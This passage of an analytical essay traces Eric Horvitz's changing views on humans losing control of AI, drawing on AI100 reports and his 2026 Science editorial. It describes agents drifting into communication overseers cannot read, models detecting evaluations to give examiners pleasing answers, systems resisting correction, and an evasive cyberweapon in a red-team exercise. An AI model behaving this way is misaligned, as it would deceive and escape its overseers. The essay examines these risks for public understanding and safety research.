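The panel mentioned one line of research relevant to the harder version of the problem, an attempt to rebuild the foundations of AI so that systems would depend less on explicit goals, which people easily specify wrongly. Russell had proposed this approach in *Human Compatible*, and it is more ambitious than the self-monitoring in the October Viewpoint. The panel then turned to dangers it considered subtler and already present, including disinformation, discrimination in medicine and excessive faith in technical solutions to social problems.

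### The 2026 report

The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel, which included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. Walsh had also served on the 2021 panel. Three authors work in Germany, according to Winter (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*, an announcement for one author's institute.

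Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, listed the panel's 12 key takeaways. None contains the phrase "loss of control". The closest is the tenth, which says that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Dietterich and Horvitz had used nearly the same words in their January essay to dismiss doomsday scenarios. The takeaway shows that a panel from Horvitz's own study no longer considers "science fiction" a good enough reason to set a risk aside. However, the panel did not specify in the takeaway which risks it meant, so this is not a finding that superintelligence is about to escape control.

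In another takeaway, the panel called cybersecurity a major area for the abuse of AI and a possible area in which "powerful AI systems might cause real-world harms". The second description seems to include harm that no human attacker intended, which would fit Anthropic's four cases of unauthorised access. The panel also included a takeaway that military AI had gone from speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts". This supports the concern about autonomous weapons that Dietterich and Horvitz raised in the October Viewpoint.

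One of the report's findings lends some support to Horvitz's side. The panel wrote that scaling, meaning the use of ever more data and computing power to build AI, had driven the main advances of the past five years but was now running into limits. New high-quality data is scarce, and the computing power for the most advanced models costs too much. AI "is not yet paying its way", the panel wrote. Shortages of data, computing power and money are external limits that could stop Good's chain of ever better machines. However, the panel did not predict that progress would stop, and expected developers to rely more on smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. AI systems now help to find better algorithms, so a shortage of data and chips may slow progress less than it would have five years ago.

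The panel also wrote that few people had foreseen where AI would be by 2026, and that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the pace continues. In a talk on the report on 18 November, Wooldridge revisited the 2021 panel's predictions. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), a notice from the Stanford institute that administers the study, he was to ask why the field's insiders underestimated how far developers could get by scaling up the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models.

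This admission weakens the earlier reassurances. The 2016 panel was calm about the threat because it did not expect certain machines soon, and the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion also depended on expectations about what AI would be able to do. If experts underestimate how fast AI improves, they are likely to underestimate how soon controlling it will become a problem. Their record of predicting AI's abilities does not show whether they were wrong about control, since a more capable machine might still be controllable, but it is a reason to give their confidence less weight than their credentials would suggest.

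The pace is also a problem for AI100's method. As Constantin noted, the panel warned that its report would already be outdated when people read it. A five-year cycle suited the slow, distant risk that Horvitz described in 2014. But ChatGPT appeared a little over a year after the 2021 report, and AI100 then published no full assessment for another four years. In the meantime, some of the study's leaders helped write *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which described a growing divide between people who focus on AI's short-term effects and those who focus on the long term, and called both critical.

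The 2026 panel found that AI governance is fragmented, that governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security, and that states agree on little about its direction. A listing for the report, on the page for Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), describes AI as a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance". Governments and developers have taken some of the precautions that Horvitz predicted, but according to the panel, these have not kept up with the technology.

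The panel was also concerned about which people control AI. It wrote that a small number of American and Chinese actors dominate the development of the most advanced AI, and that the public has had little say in how developers build and release it. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *The Dangers Of AI 'Handoverism'*, a Financial Times article of 18 November by the report's authors, argues that society should treat the use of AI as a collective choice, not as inevitable. Horvitz's 2015 forecast was about whether "we" would lose control. Even if it holds, and the companies that build these systems can always correct or stop them, most people may have no part in deciding when to do so.

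## Has Horvitz changed his mind since 2015?

Horvitz has moved from predicting that people would keep control of AI to warning that they could lose it, but late and unevenly. In April 2023 he still called fears of an AI takeover science fiction. A month later he signed a statement about the risk of human extinction, and in 2024 he helped write a paper that listed permanent loss of control among the outcomes to prevent. His public talks stayed mostly reassuring until a few months before June 2026, when he co-wrote an editorial in Science about people's shrinking ability to understand and guide AI.

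### Preparing for a danger he thought unlikely

After 2015 Horvitz kept working on the problem he had publicly played down. In June 2016 he was one of the opening speakers at a technical workshop on safety and control for AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions*. His December 2016 slides for the One Hundred Year Study on AI still included "Loss of control of AI systems" as a topic. He also joined the organising committee of a 2017 conference on beneficial AI run by the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2015 open letter.

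Early in 2017 Horvitz and the physicist Lawrence Krauss brought about 40 scientists, security experts and policy specialists to Arizona State University to work through the worst things AI might do. Musk helped pay for the meeting. TechCentral reported that participants had to submit realistic disaster scenarios set five to 25 years ahead. For each of the best entries, a red team planned the attack and a blue team tried to stop it. Krauss recalled that when planning began about two years earlier, around the time of the prize video, some gloomier backers had found Horvitz's outlook too positive.

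One scenario involved a cyberweapon that hides, resists every attempt to remove it and spreads beyond its target. The blue team argued that such a program would need so much computing power and communication that someone would notice it. The red team replied that the attackers could disguise the activity, for instance behind an addictive video game, and one participant thought the blue team had not done well. The program in this scenario is not superintelligent, but nobody can stop it. So by 2017 Horvitz was spending time on ways of losing control that his 2015 forecast had not covered.

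In July 2017 he wrote an editorial for Science on AI and society. He thought fears of superintelligence echoed age-old stories, and he gave more space to biased software, surveillance, manipulation and jobs. But he wanted researchers who disagreed about superintelligence to talk to each other, to spell out how it might arise, and to bring in engineers who know about software verification, security and fail-safe design.

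He was blunter that November, when he told a journalist that the long-term questions were interesting but "getting way too much attention right now" (Junn, 2017, *Forget killer robots*). He said, "I see no reason why powerful intelligences would be malevolent," and thought humanity was far more likely to wipe itself out than to fall to its machines. He was more worried about people using AI for propaganda.

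That last argument is weak. Horvitz gave a counterexample in his 2015 essays, a self-driving car that, without any malice, runs people over because it takes an instruction literally. A much more capable system could resist correction for a similar reason, if correction would stop it from finishing its task. His comparison with human self-destruction also proves little, since a danger can be much smaller than nuclear war and still be large.

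### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Horvitz had early access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 from August 2022, and he co-wrote a paper that described "sparks" of general intelligence in it. By April 2023, more than 20,000 people, including Musk, had signed a letter asking developers to pause for six months. Horvitz said he respected the signers, but he called the request ill-defined and preferred to speed up research, according to Mathews (2023), in *Microsoft's chief scientific officer, one of the world's leading A.I. experts*.

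Mathews asked Horvitz what worried him least, and he named "science-fiction-centric notions" of AI taking over, in which machines outsmart people and people cannot escape. He was most worried about disinformation, manipulation and impersonation by human users. Later in the interview he said of the models, "We don't understand everything about what's happening", and added that no one did yet. These answers are hard to reconcile. If no one fully understands the models, confidence that their successors won't outsmart people needs some other basis, and he did not give one.

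The interview shows more clearly than the 2015 video what Horvitz means by precautions. He estimated that more than 120 people had worked on the safety of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Even so, he thought a limited public release was one of the best tests available, because outsiders tried things that the company's own testers had not, such as keeping a chat going for hours to derail it. A limited release is a sensible way to find faults that a company can fix afterwards, but it would be a bad way to test whether a system resists being fixed.

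On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Horvitz signed it, as did Gates, whose views reporters had contrasted with Horvitz's in 2015. The same day, in *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing*, Horvitz (2023) introduced a series of essays on the good that AI could do and wrote that AI's future was "not a predetermined path".

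The signature doesn't prove that Horvitz changed his mind. The sentence he signed covers a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen as well as an AI that escapes control, and he was certainly worried about misuse. Signing also doesn't imply a belief that extinction is likely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to eight million deaths, which is enough to make reducing the risk a global priority. Horvitz, who was trained in decision theory, could have signed for that reason while still thinking that people would very probably stay in control.

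### What he wrote in 2024

Horvitz broke most clearly with his 2015 position in April 2024, when he and three other leaders of AI100 published ten priorities for AI. In the last priority, on catastrophic outcomes, they asked researchers to simulate and guard against, among other things, "inescapable dependencies or irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". In October 2015 Horvitz had asked for study of "even temporary losses of control". He now accepted that a loss might be permanent, and listed it with engineered pathogens as a threat to plan for. They did not say how likely they thought it was.

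Several of the other priorities are also relevant to control. They wanted research into why large models suddenly acquire new abilities, more openness from the companies that build the largest models, and audits and laws that encourage developers to report unexpected behaviour. They also wanted diplomats to work on AI safety with every country, including authoritarian ones. A separate item dealt with slow psychological effects, such as relying too much on AI, which became a main theme of the 2026 editorial.

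The paper also called for laws to "preclude deployment of powerful AI systems" that fail standards of due diligence. This was new for Horvitz. In the January 2015 essay, holding back an unsafe system was the developer's duty. In the April 2023 interview, he preferred to let existing agencies regulate particular uses, as they already do for cars and housing. A law that blocks the release of a whole system makes sense only if some developers would otherwise release it, so by 2024 he was apparently less willing to trust developers to hold back unsafe systems themselves.

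In June, Horvitz (2024) wrote in *A Moment in Time for AI*, an essay he wrote alone, that AI's capabilities were "emerging faster than our understanding of their underlying principles". He had spent much of his career on systems built from probability theory, in which each part had a clear meaning and researchers could explain how the system reached its answer. Neural networks lack that clarity, so researchers have to study them by experiment, roughly as biologists study nervous systems. He hoped theory would catch up over the next decade.

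This matters for the remedies he proposed in 2015. Formal verification needs a precise specification and a program that engineers can reason about. Nobody can write a complete specification for "behave helpfully", and a neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no person chose. Self-monitoring is also difficult when the designer does not know what the system is doing internally.

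But the essay Horvitz wrote alone in June lists disinformation, biosecurity, fairness, safety, reliability, privacy and security as recognised risks, and the list does not include losing control. He did ask for closer study of AI's effects on "human dignity and agency". The omission came only two months after the ten priorities, which suggests that some of the stronger wording in April may have come from his co-authors, although he put his name to it.

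### Reassuring talks

Horvitz's public emphasis stayed much the same. On a podcast in January 2025 (transcript in Masters of Scale's *Flourishing in the age of AI*), he named two main concerns, disinformation and the use of AI to design toxins. He said neural networks had left him and his colleagues "mystified", which he found exciting. He also described a Microsoft committee on AI ethics, which he co-founded in 2016, and said it had reviewed hundreds of cases and stopped some projects. The committee looks for physical or psychological harm, effects on people's opportunities, and threats to human rights. Its work is evidence of the proactive care he forecast in 2015, although none of these three criteria covers whether people could still correct or stop the system.

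At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 29 October 2025, Horvitz described how his team had got AI-altered versions of a toxin past a biotech company's screening software. The Tech's *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils* reported that he also worried about what the reporter called a "disempowering effect on human agency and creativity". In his example, a tool that suggests changes to an essay helps the writer, while one that produces the whole essay takes over the writer's part. He argued that current AI could not accurately infer what people want or make their decisions for them.

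In February 2026, a Stanford student asked Horvitz about the most important open questions in assessing safety. He replied that the companies that make AI models will at some point "become like electric power companies". The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026) interprets this as meaning that they cannot guarantee safety in every use of their product. If so, the careful developers in his 2015 forecast can't ensure safety alone. The comparison is limited, because electricity does not make plans or resist being switched off. One audience member was pleased that he had turned away from Silicon Valley's "alarmist nature".

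### The 2026 editorial

Less than four months later, on 4 June 2026, Science published *A narrowing window to understand AI*, by Horvitz and Robert West, a researcher at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. In a passage quoted in Pettersen's *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026), they warned that without sustained effort people may end up relying on AI that they can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up*, they argued that even partial understanding helps people catch a risk before it is too deeply embedded to undo. They did not demand that anyone understand every parameter of a model.

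Horvitz and West began with AI that designs AI. Developers increasingly use AI systems to build and improve others, in cycles that "can outpace human understanding". Suppose an AI tries thousands of changes to a model, keeps those that raise its score, and hands the result to the next round. After many rounds people can see that the model is better, but no person chose the changes, and perhaps nobody knows why they worked. The changes also take place in what Horvitz and West called "high-dimensional spaces that resist intuition". A model has billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can picture how they act together. TechRadar calls the result operational opacity. Horvitz and West propose that a system that contributes to its own development should also produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine.

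The remedy has two difficulties. People need time to read explanations, and a company racing its competitors has a reason to skip them. An explanation can also be persuasive without describing what really produced the result. An explanation would be more useful if people could test it, for example by using it to predict how the model will behave after the next change.

Their next concern was communication among AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Agents that work together in large numbers may drift away from human language and human ways of reasoning, even without any intention to hide. If developers reward a group of agents only for finishing a job quickly, a shorthand that people cannot read will work as well as English, or better. The agents would still behave coherently, but an outsider reading their messages could not work out how they reached a decision.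 Horvitz and West called this interactional opacity. They wanted researchers to study such groups closely and to encourage forms of communication that people can follow. These may be slower, so whether developers accept them will depend on how much they value being able to check the agents' decisions.

Horvitz and West were also concerned about what AI learns about people. An assistant that stays with someone for months can model more than the person's preferences and may capture "latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty, and the need for social belonging". People would then become easier for the system to read, while it became harder for them to read. If its developers train it to win approval or hold attention, it can use that knowledge to remove friction, and its users may gradually become less curious and sceptical. 刘 (2026), in a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*,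 adds that AI's answers might increasingly fit what people expect instead of what is true. Horvitz and West therefore thought people must monitor how AI changes their own goals and judgement, as well as what it does.

In October Horvitz had argued that AI could not accurately infer what people want. The two positions are compatible, since in October he was talking about current systems and in June about where they may lead. A system can also flatter someone without understanding them well. But by June he was evidently taking the possibility more seriously.

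Tests have a related weakness. A model that can tell when it is being evaluated might give the answers its evaluators hope for, and its good results would then be weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. Horvitz and West proposed supplementing the usual benchmarks with tests that are closer to real use. This should help, because a realistic test is harder to recognise, but a more capable model may also be better at recognising it. The problem also affects their other remedies, because a model that can learn to satisfy examiners can learn to write explanations they like.

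They also described a more subtle danger, that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". No technical fix addresses this directly. A person who has accepted a hundred good recommendations has little reason to check the next one, and after a few years may no longer know how. Pettersen suggests that a system is still intelligible if people can ask what its assessment is based on, what its designers built it to optimise and who is responsible if it causes harm. Many systems could meet this practical standard, but it only works if people keep asking.

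### 2015 and 2026 compared

In 2015 Horvitz dismissed fears of a superintelligence that defies human wishes. His fear in the 2026 editorial is that people will gradually come to depend on systems they no longer understand, which could happen with much less capable AI. So the editorial does not flatly contradict the 2015 sentence, which was about "certain kinds of intelligences". But the outcomes overlap, because people who cannot effectively guide a system have lost control of it in the ordinary sense, whether or not it is smarter than they are.

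On the likelihood of losing control of AI, Horvitz went from "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen" to "we may". His view of the timing has changed more. The October 2015 Viewpoint said the risks might be "far in the future" and treated runaway self-design as contrary to what computer scientists knew about complexity. The editorial says that AI systems that design other AI systems already exist. METR's later estimate of faster progress at Anthropic somewhat supports the worry about pace.

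His remedies have changed least. In both years he wanted more research, better monitoring and systems that keep people informed. The 2015 essays called for AI that works out what people intend and asks for directions, while the editorial calls for AI that explains itself in terms people can check. That change is reasonable, since he has come to doubt that people understand how these systems work. The remedies that TechRadar lists include neither a pause nor the legal bar on deployment that he supported in 2024, so on this point the editorial is milder than the ten priorities.

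### Did he reverse himself?

One can read this as a reversal. Horvitz said people would not lose control of AI, and eleven years later he warned that they might. He also asked researchers to simulate permanent losses of control, after earlier calling the feared scenarios science fiction. Though he had doubted that self-improving AI was feasible, he later described an early form of it as a fact.

The other reading is that he always thought control depended on effort and now doubts that the effort is sufficient. There is good evidence for this too. His 2014 memo treated uncontrollable superintelligence as an open question, he spent a weekend in Arizona working through disaster scenarios, and the editorial's warning applies only if people fail to make "sustained efforts". He could have become more worried because people were doing too little, without changing his mind about whether AI can be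 controlled.

This second reading is more accurate about his reasons, but it is too generous to him. His 2015 forecast did not depend on the condition that people take care, because he also predicted that they would be "very proactive". The possibility that people will lose interest in guiding AI is nearly the opposite of that prediction, so he changed his mind about people at least as much as about machines.

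The experience that changed his view is harder to identify. GPT-4 surprised him in 2022, but he still ranked a takeover last among his worries eight months later, so the model's abilities alone do not explain the shift. He did not discuss the 2015 sentence in the interviews of 2017 and 2023, the 2024 essay or the podcast. He has never given a probability for either position, so his estimate of the danger may have risen from almost nothing to a few per cent, or by much more.
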